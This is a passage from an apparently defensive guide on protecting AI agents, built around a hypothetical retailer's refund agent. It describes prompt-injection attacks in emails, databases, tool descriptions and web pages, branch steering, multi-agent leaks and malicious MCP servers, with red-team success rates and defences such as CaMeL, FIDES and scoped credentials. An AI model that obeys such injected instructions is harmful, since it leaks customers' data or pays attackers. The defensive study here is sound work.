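| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Not given | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not given | 8.5% within 15 |

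GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards, so the companies must have used different attacks or settings, and Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared directly with Astra's 8.5%. Sol was ten times as likely to fail as Opus 5 in Anthropic's card, and about three times as likely to fail as Astra in OpenAI's. Opus 5 is therefore probably more resistant than Astra, but a single test of both would be much better evidence. Gray Swan also gives each participating company the attacks that worked on its models. If companies train on these attacks, their scores on later Gray Swan tests may overstate their models' resistance.

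The best result for these methods comes from web browsing. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat had reported a 31% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 before Anthropic's additional safeguards. This large improvement in a few months makes the most pessimistic reading of Nasr and colleagues look out of date. But zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%, and the test covered Anthropic's own browser software.

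Results for one kind of work may not apply to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The retailer should look for results from agents that use business tools, and check how many attempts each figure is based on.

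The number of attempts matters because a low rate adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker could send the refund agent 100 emails in a day and account for only 5% of its mail. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 18%.

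Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimates differ from the measured rates in the table. For Opus 4.5, the formula turns 4.7% for one attempt into about 38% for ten and 99% for 100, while Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios, so further attempts there achieve little. In the competition, nobody beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The formula may therefore overstate the risk in scenarios that the model handles well, and understate it in scenarios that the model handles badly or when the attacker learns from each failure. The retailer won't know which applies to its refund agent until it has tested its own deployment.

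### What the retailer gains from these measures

ASD's ACSC says that strong input controls "can partially mitigate" many common risks, and the evidence supports this. Filters stop crude attacks. An attacker who copies an old prompt injection from the internet will probably fail against a current model, but one who studies the retailer's agent for a week is much more likely to succeed.

The choice of model probably matters more than any label or classifier the retailer adds. In Anthropic's comparison, two models on sale at the same time differed tenfold. The retailer should prefer a model with good results in outside tests, and check those results again before switching to a new version. It should also strip each email to its visible text, mark that text as untrusted, and run a classifier that passes suspicious messages to staff.

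The classifier's alarms can also warn of further attempts. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends logging enough to notice the failed ones. If the classifier flags five emails about the same order, that is a reason to pause refunds on it, because the classifier might miss a sixth.

These measures make an attack less likely, but the retailer could still lose $4,000 in the two hours before it stops one. That figure depends on limits that the payment system still has to enforce. The retailer can reduce the risk further by designing the agent so that a customer's words never determine which action it takes.

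## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

An injected instruction can do little if the model that reads it has no tools and the software that takes actions never receives the text. This defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

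They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet this standard, so each of their six patterns limits what an agent can do. They illustrate the patterns with ten case studies but don't test them against attacks. The case for each pattern therefore rests on reasoning that is usually simple enough to check by hand.

### Six design patterns

The action-selector pattern uses the model only to match a request to one of a fixed set of actions, and the model never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password page. Developers have to think of every useful action in advance, and the agent turns away reasonable requests that they didn't anticipate.

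In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user wants today's schedule sent to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change the contents of the planned one. The agent also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected. Steps that look harmless can still be dangerous. For example, an agent that plans only to find and move files might move confidential ones to a public drive.

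The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that can return only a narrow answer. To collect this month's invoices, for example, each model returns "yes" or "no" for whether its file is one of them, and a second step gathers the files marked "yes". A malicious file can be wrongly included, as a fake invoice could be anyway, but it can't affect how the system treats the other files. This pattern works only for tasks that can be divided into separate documents.

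The dual LLM pattern comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `$summary`. The privileged model can pass that name to a tool, but it has to plan without access to the answer itself.

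Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write a program that can call tools and quarantined models. The program can include loops and conditions, so it can handle a request such as telling all the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, however many there are. But the model has to write the program without seeing the data, and injected text can still alter the contents of a message the program sends.

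Context minimisation deals with users who are themselves hostile. A car buyer might ask for a quote and add text meant to talk the model into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the buyer's message before the model writes its reply. The reply can't take account of anything else the buyer said.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

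### CaMeL

The dual LLM pattern can still let an attacker change the data that a planned action uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes may get it to return a different address, and the assistant would then send the document there while following its plan exactly.

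Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, identified this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

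1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It records that the contents are untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks the address as derived from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
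5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy allows only known recipients and this address is unknown, the system can ask the user.

CaMeL calls its marks capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it, so they are closer to labels than to the capabilities Hardy proposed for his compiler.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that these marks complement a sandbox. CaMeL can block an email because of where its contents came from, even if the sandbox permits outgoing mail.

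Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that their approach, CaMeL, "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) later tested CaMeL with other models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several cooperating agents. They ran 949 attacks in each configuration.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL on every agent |
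|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

GPT-5.5 therefore completed fewer tasks without any measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model didn't need CaMeL, because adaptive attacks might still succeed. For the newest models, the main argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

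Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any security policies, since any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore cover the separation of plan from data but not the policy check that protects Bob's document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on policy checks halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo. The paper presents an alternative to CaMeL, so an independent measurement would be useful, but a drop is plausible because a stricter system blocks more legitimate work.

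### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose its next step as it goes along, and uses labels to limit what it can do after it has seen untrusted or private data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it, and an integrity label, which can list who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces *x* and *y*, software works out the label of the result:

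$$\text{readers}(x,y)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(x,y)=\text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y)$$

Only people allowed to read both pieces may read the combination, and anyone who could have written either piece may have influenced it.

An example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how the first rule can prevent a leak when nobody is attacking. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't send Marco a reply on its own.

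For integrity, many systems need only two labels, trusted and untrusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to add it to the calendar. FIDES can handle this as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails. Software labels them untrusted, stores them in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether any email requests a meeting. Software restricts the answer to yes or no.
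3. The main model looks at the answer. An attacker may have made it false, but a single yes or no can't carry an instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. Before adding the event, software checks the labels against the policy for that tool.

The policy can treat answers differently depending on how much information they can hold. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight options carries at most three. Free text has no such limit, so a policy might let an untrusted yes or no influence a calendar entry but block an entry that the main model requested after reading the emails directly.

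Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using a fixed attack that names the agent's tools. The counts of successful attacks below come from the researchers' own review, which removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
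| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks equally well with FIDES and with an ordinary agent. FIDES makes the checks less disruptive by hiding untrusted text until the agent needs it. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks. A company that runs an agent without checks would care more about the fall in task completion from 84% to 50%.

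Better models reduce this performance loss. With o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points. With the checks off, FIDES trailed the ordinary agent by only 6.3 points. Both models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables.

I have more doubts about the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so they knew where every attack would come from. A company doesn't know that and could easily get a label wrong, as shown by the Agentforce case, in which a public web form fed a sales database. The tests also left out the enforced yes-or-no answers, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

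FIDES is designed to ignore some leaks. If an agent sends a routine email only when someone's salary is above a certain level, anyone who sees the email learns something about the salary, even though the text doesn't mention it. Blocking every such inference would require forbidding almost all public actions once the agent had read anything private. Garby and colleagues accept that these exceptions are defensible but object that they are hard to audit, because a reviewer can't distinguish an intended exception from a real leak.

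### Attacks that follow the plan

A plan often contains conditions, and untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, calls attacks that exploit this "branch steering". For example, a fake button on a web page can make the agent take a dangerous branch that its plan already allowed. The attacker adds no instructions, so separating instructions from data doesn't prevent the attack.

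*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes setting limits on each branch's web requests and MCP tools before the agent starts. It also introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks for measuring these attacks. Screen-based agents are the most exposed because so much of what they do depends on what they see on a page, but any plan with an "if" is exposed to some degree.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent collects job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a third agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The researchers planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinator passed it to the third agent as part of its request. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants'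 details to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. An interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel. This stopped the few attacks that had succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and it lowered the task completion rate of the two strongest models by less than one additional percentage point. A company that connects a protected agent to another agent should therefore check how they exchange text, even if both have passed their own tests.

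Garby and colleagues found smaller faults in how CaMeL tracks private data. In one example, simplified here, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as private. The program can then send an email that depends on `rich`, which reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries programs after a failure without tracking what the failures reveal, so someone who can trigger enough retries could extract a secret one bit at a time.

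Both leaks require a program with a particular structure, and an outsider can't write the program by sending an email. The leaks probably matter more when the person making the request is hostile. CaMeL has no formal proof of security, and its creators have called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language whose label tracking they verified with a proof checker. Attacks on the agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off.

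Other proposals would check an agent's program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's restricted Python doesn't let the model define its own functions, and that CaMeL's marks disappear once a value enters a model's conversation. It proposes a compiler that rejects unsafe code and lets agents use a full programming language. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan beforehand.

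### From research to products

FIDES is further along than most of this work, and Microsoft added it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker submits a report instructing the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may be fooled into reading the file, but reading it marks the agent's conversation as private, and the policy then blocks the public comment.

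Microsoft has marked the feature as experimental. Its default settings sensibly hide untrusted results from the main model, but they also treat any tool without a label as trusted and public. This is risky because if a developer forgets to label the tool that reads customers' emails, the policy will treat those emails as trusted. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter default. Until it adopts one, developers should label every tool.

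Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on labels for GitHub's MCP server and for Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Trusting everything in private repositories seems lenient, because an employee can paste a stranger's bug report into one. In Copilot CLI, users have to switch the feature on, and it covers only some of GitHub's tools.

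Microsoft's two posts explain how to use the labels but give no figures for attacks blocked or tasks completed in live use. The evidence that these designs work still comes mainly from benchmarks and reasoning about how they are built.

### Rebuilding the refund agent

The refund agent does the same job 2,000 times a day, so it doesn't need a model to write a new plan for each email. The retailer's developers can write the plan once, as an ordinary program with four parts.

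| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader (a model without tools) | The visible text of one email | Return a ten-digit order number and one of five reasons |
| Checker (ordinary software) | The reader's answer, and the sender's identity from the mail system | Reject the answer, send the case to staff or pass it on |
| Refund component | The reason, and the order's prices, discounts and dates | Request a refund on that order |
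| Payment system | The order number and amount | Pay within its own limits |

The five reasons are "damaged", "wrong item", "never arrived", "returned" and "other". Software forces the reader's answer into this format. The reader starts a new conversation for each email so that one customer's text can't affect another's refund. The checker confirms that the order belongs to the sender and sends every "other" case to staff.

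Suppose an attacker has three orders that qualify for a refund. However cleverly the email is written, the checker will accept only this many answers:

**3 orders × 5 reasons = 15 possible answers**

Three of those go to staff. The other 12 can lead to a payment, and the retailer can examine them all before the agent goes live. An email can no longer get the agent to look up other people's orders or send them to an outside server, because the reader can't look anything up and the checker only looks up the sender's own orders.

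The refund component can be a short program with a table of rules. If the retailer instead uses a model that writes Python scripts to handle complicated discounts, that model must not receive the delivery notes in the order record. Customers type those notes, so an attacker could use them to deliver the instruction that no longer works in an email.

This is essentially the web form the retailer considered earlier, except that a model fills it in. Customers can describe their problem in their own words, but the payment still depends on only two fields.

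### What can still go wrong

A customer whose kettle works can write that it arrived broken. The reader correctly returns "damaged", the checker finds a real order, and the retailer pays. This kind of branch steering takes no technical skill, and the customer could tell the same lie on a web form or to a human employee.

The design does make large-scale fraud harder. The retailer's estimated loss of $4,000 was based on 80 refunds of $50 in two hours. If the payment system allows only one refund per order, the fraudster needs 80 real orders. Limiting repeated claims or requesting a photograph would help further, but the models cannot establish whether a kettle is broken, however they are arranged.

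Someone might also forge another customer's email address. They would gain little, since the refund goes to the real customer's card, but they could still cause refunds that nobody requested. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate senders, and the checker should reject emails that fail authentication.

The reader will sometimes be wrong. It might return "damaged" for an email about a late parcel, and that answer would look as well-formed as a correct one. Staff therefore need to be able to compare past refunds with the original emails.

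A later change may undo the protection. Someone at the retailer may want the reader to add a sentence of explanation so that a model in the refund component can handle unusual cases better. That sentence can carry an injected instruction from the email to the refund component, which requests payments. Staff can read the explanation with some caution, but the refund component should never receive it.

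### What the retailer gives up

Real emails don't always fit five reasons. A customer may write that two of six glasses arrived broken, that she'd like to keep the other four, and that one was a gift for her sister. The original agent might have worked out a fair refund. The new one returns "other", and an employee has to handle it. If 15% of emails ended up there and each took three minutes, the cost would be:

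**2,000 emails × 15% × 3 minutes = 900 minutes, or 15 hours of work a day**

That is about two full-time employees. The retailer can add reasons to the list as patterns emerge, and a "partly damaged" option with a number from one to six would cover the glasses. Each addition gives an attacker a few more answers to choose from, so someone has to decide whether it is worth the risk.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's main limitations. Willison, who praises the system, says requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", since he finds them hard himself. In Microsoft's prototype for adding labels to other MCP servers, each tool needs a description of its output, a function that passes labels along and a policy. This is manageable for the refund agent, which has a handful of tools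 and one purpose. It would be much harder for a general office assistant with 50 tools, the kind of agent most likely to get requests nobody planned for.

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in the data. In many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as Costa and colleagues intended, because it can't distinguish genuine instructions in the file from planted ones. By their count, the right sequence of steps depended on the data in 43.8% of banking tasks but only 5% of workspace tasks, so this approach limits agents much more in some jobs than in others.

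The refund agent will face this problem when a customer asks for the money to go to a new card because the old one has expired. The request is common and usually honest, but a thief would ask for the same thing. The retailer could add "new card" to the reader's list and send every such case to staff, who can contact the customer using the details already on file.

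## Granting tools and credentials

The redesigned refund agent can request only 12 kinds of payment. But if it logs in to the payment system with a password that permits any refund on any order, someone who steals the password can bypass that limit. The retailer therefore has to limit both what each tool can do and what each credential allows. A credential is anything that proves its holder may use a system, such as a password or an access token.

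### Keeping an inventory of tools

OpenAI advises companies to treat each tool as "a capability grant, not a convenience". The company should record who owns the tool, which agents may use it and what effect it should have. The refund agent's software uses four tools:

| Tool | Owner | Expected effect | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Customer service | Returns the visible text of one email and the sender's identity | Read |
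| Look up order | Order database team | Returns one order that belongs to the sender | Read |
| Run refund script | Engineering | Returns one amount | None outside the sandbox |
| Request refund | Finance | Pays one amount to the card used for one order | Write |

The expected effect needs to be specific. Suppose an update let a refund tool pay any card. If the expected effect were "pays one amount to the card used for one order", it would no longer be accurate, and the owner would have to review the new option. Nobody would notice the change if it were "handles refunds", because that would still be accurate.

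Reading and writing should be separate tools with separate credentials. If one tool can both look up and edit orders, every agent that needs to look up an order can also change it. The lookup tool's credential should be read-only, because otherwise a bug in the tool could change an order.

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket permission to act for them, which could include reading and writing in all their repositories, private and public. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository. A credential limited to a single repository would have prevented this.

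### Approving tools and versions

ASD's ACSC recommends an allowlist of tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure. It warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names that match or resemble those of legitimate ones. The NSA adds that some systems look up tool names in public registries automatically, so a tool with the right name can replace the one the company meant to use. A harness can avoid this by adding a prefix to each tool's name to show which server it came from. The company should choose the prefix, since two servers can give themselves the same name.

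The attack on Cline, which compromised the coding agent's production releases, shows why an allowlist should include versions. A company that had approved Cline and installed every new release automatically could have received a compromised one. If it had pinned the version it reviewed, it would have received the next release only after someone checked it.

Pinning tools to approved versions also delays security fixes. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code remotely. The NSA notes that version 0.14.1 fixed it. A company pinned to an older version would still have had the flaw, so tool owners need a fast way to approve security updates. They also need to know whether anyone still writes those updates, because many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers.

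### How an MCP server can mislead an agent

An MCP server sends the harness a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. The harness normally puts these descriptions in the prompt, so whoever runs the server can influence the model before it reads any email. ASD's ACSC warns that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language.

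Tool descriptions can also contain injected instructions. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions caused the agent's software to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use, so a review at installation would have found nothing wrong.

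The retailer can detect such a switch by saving the approved name, description and input format of every tool and comparing them with what the server sends each time. If anything differs, the harness should withhold the tool until its owner has reviewed the change. MCP lets servers announce that their tool list has changed, but a malicious server can skip the announcement.

This comparison misses changes to a server's code that leave its description the same. The retailer cannot see such a change on a server that someone else runs. For sensitive work, it should run a reviewed copy on its own machines, and it should send outside servers only data whose disclosure it could tolerate.

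A tool's replies can also carry injected instructions, even when the server isn't malicious. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server declare the format of its replies, and the *Tools* section of its specification (2026) recommends that the harness check each reply against that format. This works well for a refund script that must return a number, but does little for replies containing free text, because an injected instruction is also valid text.

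Servers can also attach labels, called annotations, that describe how a tool behaves. The specification requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could label a tool as harmless when it deletes records.

A malicious server can exploit the harness without fooling the model. When a harness connects, the server gives it an address for login information. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the server can instead supply an address inside the company's network, such as that of the internal service from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. The harness would request that address without any decision by the model, and details of the response might then reach the attacker. The guidance recommends blocking private addresses and sending these requests through a proxy that enforces the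 block.

### What the MCP specification requires

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls it the largest revision since the protocol's launch. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth, a widely used method of letting one program use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence:

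1. The harness contacts an MCP server without a token. The server refuses and indicates which authorisation server to use and which permissions the request needs.
2. The harness opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser, and the user approves the access.
3. The authorisation server gives the harness an access token for that one MCP server.
4. The harness includes the token in every request, and the MCP server checks each time that the token is valid and meant for it.

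The last check stops an attacker who steals a token for one service from using it at another. For the same reason, an MCP server must not pass the harness's token on to a third service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to obtain a separate token. If servers forwarded tokens, the third service's logs might also show a request as coming from the wrong program, which would make an attack harder to investigate.

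How much of this a company gets depends on which rules are mandatory.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Use authorisation at all | Optional |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Required where the server uses these authorisation rules |
| Never forward the harness's token to another service | Required where the server uses these authorisation rules |
| Check inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls | Required of servers |
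| Issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Recommended |

The NSA criticised MCP in May 2026 for making authorisation optional and not requiring tokens to expire. The protocol's July revision keeps authorisation optional and only recommends short-lived tokens. It also removes sessions, so the NSA's warning about session hijacking now matters mainly for older servers. A buyer therefore learns little about security from a vendor's claim that its product supports MCP, and should ask whether the server requires a token and how long each token lasts.

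Since the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier for the model to include in its next call. An attacker might get the model to send someone else's identifier. The protocol's guidance is that servers with authenticated callers should not treat having the identifier as permission, and should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. Servers need to make the same check when a call includes an order number.

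Another part of the specification can widen an agent's access over time. If a token lacks a permission, the server can refuse the request and name the missing permission. The harness should then request a token with all its earlier permissions plus the new one. This saves a user from repeated approvals, but an agent that does many kinds of task can end up with one token that covers them all. Using a new token for each task avoids this. A program that acts on its own behalf may instead give up at the first refusal. The refund agent should do so, because it has no legitimate need for more access halfway through a refund.

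### Testing tools in combination

Tools that each pass a review may still be dangerous together, as the lethal trifecta shows. OpenAI recommends testing such combinations. It warns about pairing sensitive data with outside messages, and about a shell with unrestricted network access, which can bypass limits on other tools. For example, if a company's mail tool can write only to colleagues, an agent with such a shell can still send the same data directly to an outside server.

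A blog post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes a similar point about shells and treats the risk as a property of the whole session. The company therefore has to reassess the combination whenever an agent gains a tool.

The number of tool combinations grows quickly. Four tools make six pairs, which someone can check in an afternoon, but 50 tools make 1,225. A company with that many can sort them by what they do, such as reading private data, sending data out or running code, and test the dangerous combinations of categories first.

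A useful way to test the controls is to add an invented customer to a copy of the order database and try to send that customer's address to a test server outside the company. The tester should replace the model with a short script that calls the tools in the harmful order, because the real model might decline, and the tester would then not learn whether the controls would have stopped it.

### Giving the agent its own identity

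A system has to identify which agent is calling before it can determine what that agent may do. Companies sometimes let several agents share one key, or let an agent use an employee's login. The logs then cannot show which agent acted, and cancelling the key stops all of them. An attacker who steals the key can also pose as any of them.

ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic key or certificate. It also recommends that the company keep a register of agents and their roles, refuse any key that isn't on it, and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. OpenAI says an agent's identity should also include a list of its software components, the machine process that runs it and the task it is working on.

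The identity shows who is calling, but it should not authorise the work by itself. ASD's ACSC illustrates the danger with another confused deputy, a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't one of the IT staff with that right.

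The company can prevent it by allowing only what the agent, the person and the task all permit:

$$\text{allowed}=\text{agent's permissions}\cap\text{requester's permissions}\cap\text{task's limits}$$

The employee has no right to delete firewall logs, and installing an update doesn't require deleting them, so the request fails on two counts. The system that stores the logs can apply this rule only if each request comes with reliable evidence of who asked and for what. The agent's own statement isn't enough, because an attacker might have influenced the agent.

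### Following one refund from email to payment

OpenAI's approach uses a task token, which ties a piece of work to the agent and to the person or system that started it. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential whenever it needs to use a particular system.

Suppose a customer writes that a $32 kettle arrived broken. The retailer could handle the refund like this, with lifetimes chosen for illustration:

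1. **Identity.** The harness proves its identity to the company's identity service with its own key. This gives it no right to pay anyone.
2. **Task token.** The mail system authenticates the sender. Software outside the agent then issues a token that names the refund agent, the customer and the purpose, and expires after 15 minutes.
3. **Decision.** The reader returns the order number and "damaged". The checker confirms that the order belongs to the customer, and the refund component works out that she is owed $32.
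4. **Exchange.** The harness sends the task token, order number and amount to a credential broker, a service that keeps secrets away from the agent and issues short-lived, narrow access for one task. The broker checks that the order belongs to the customer named in the token, and that the amount is no more than she paid. It then issues a refund token for that order and exactly $32, which only the payment system accepts, once, within five minutes.
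5. **Check at the payment system.** The payment system confirms that the broker issued the token and that nobody has altered it. It also checks its own records for earlier refunds on the order and applies its usual limits.
6. **Expiry.** Once the payment system has paid, it refuses to accept the token again. If something goes wrong before then, the token expires anyway.

The broker's own check in the fourth step is essential. If the broker issued a token for whatever amount the harness requested, a mistaken refund component could get a token for a $50 refund on a $32 kettle, and the request would look properly authorised.

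The single-use rule can also prevent duplicate refunds after a common fault. If the connection fails just after the payment, the harness may receive no confirmation that the refund went through and may send the request again. The NSA notes that MCP itself doesn't prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice, but the payment system can recognise the used token and return the original result.

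Many payment systems cannot accept a token limited to a single order and amount. The retailer can instead put a small program between the agent and the payment system. This program holds the real login, checks the refund token and passes on only the payment that the token describes. The agent must have no other route to the payment system, so the network allowlist should include this program and not the payment system.

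The log should record the customer, agent, task, token and payment together. Staff investigating a refund can then see on whose authority the agent made it.

### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Some developers put a password or key in an agent's instructions so that the model can use it. The key goes to the model provider with every prompt and may end up in logs. An attacker can also inject instructions to reveal the key or use it for something else. The model doesn't need the key to request a refund, for example, because ordinary software can add it after the model makes the request.

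Keys are more commonly stored in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives to a program and that other programs it starts usually inherit. NVIDIA points out that developers' machines often hold keys there, as well as in files, and that processes inside a sandbox may be able to read them even when the task doesn't need them. A script the agent wrote can then print a key, which puts it in the prompt. NVIDIA considers exposed secrets a risk even with network controls in place. The allowlist may permit access to the service that the key opens.

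One recommended approach is to start the sandbox with no credentials and add only those the current task requires, ideally through a broker that the agent cannot access directly. An attacker who controls the agent can then use only the access granted for that task.

This advice is in tension with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for local servers. Under those rules, a server that the harness starts on its own machine and communicates with directly should take its credentials from the environment instead of following the OAuth procedure. This need not expose the credentials to the agent if each server runs under its own user account, with an environment that the agent's scripts cannot read. The retailer can also put a short-lived token there to limit the damage from a leak.

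A broker holds or can issue credentials for many systems, which makes it an attractive target. An attacker who takes over the harness can also get the broker to grant any request that the current task permits. If the broker stops working, refunds stop too, and the harness should then pass emails to staff. It must not fall back on a stored password.

### Checking permission at the moment of use

A company may check permissions when an agent starts and reuse the result for the rest of the day. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can exploit such an outdated "allow" decision. In its hypothetical example, a scheduling component is compromised, and the attacker can use sensitive account functions because the agent still relies on the earlier permission check.

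Permissions also go out of date without an attack. Suppose the agent confirms at 9:00 that an order is eligible for a refund, and an employee refunds it by phone at 9:10. If the agent pays at 9:15 based on its earlier check, the customer receives the money twice. The payment system can prevent this by checking its records just before it pays.

ASD's ACSC recommends verifying identity and permission for each request at a central decision point. Even with three checks for each of 2,000 emails a day, the retailer would make only 6,000 checks, or about one every 14 seconds, which is a negligible load. An agent that makes thousands of calls a minute might need to reuse some results briefly, but only for low-risk reads. A central service can also fail or hold outdated information, which is another reason for the payment system to check its own records.

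### Standards still in draft

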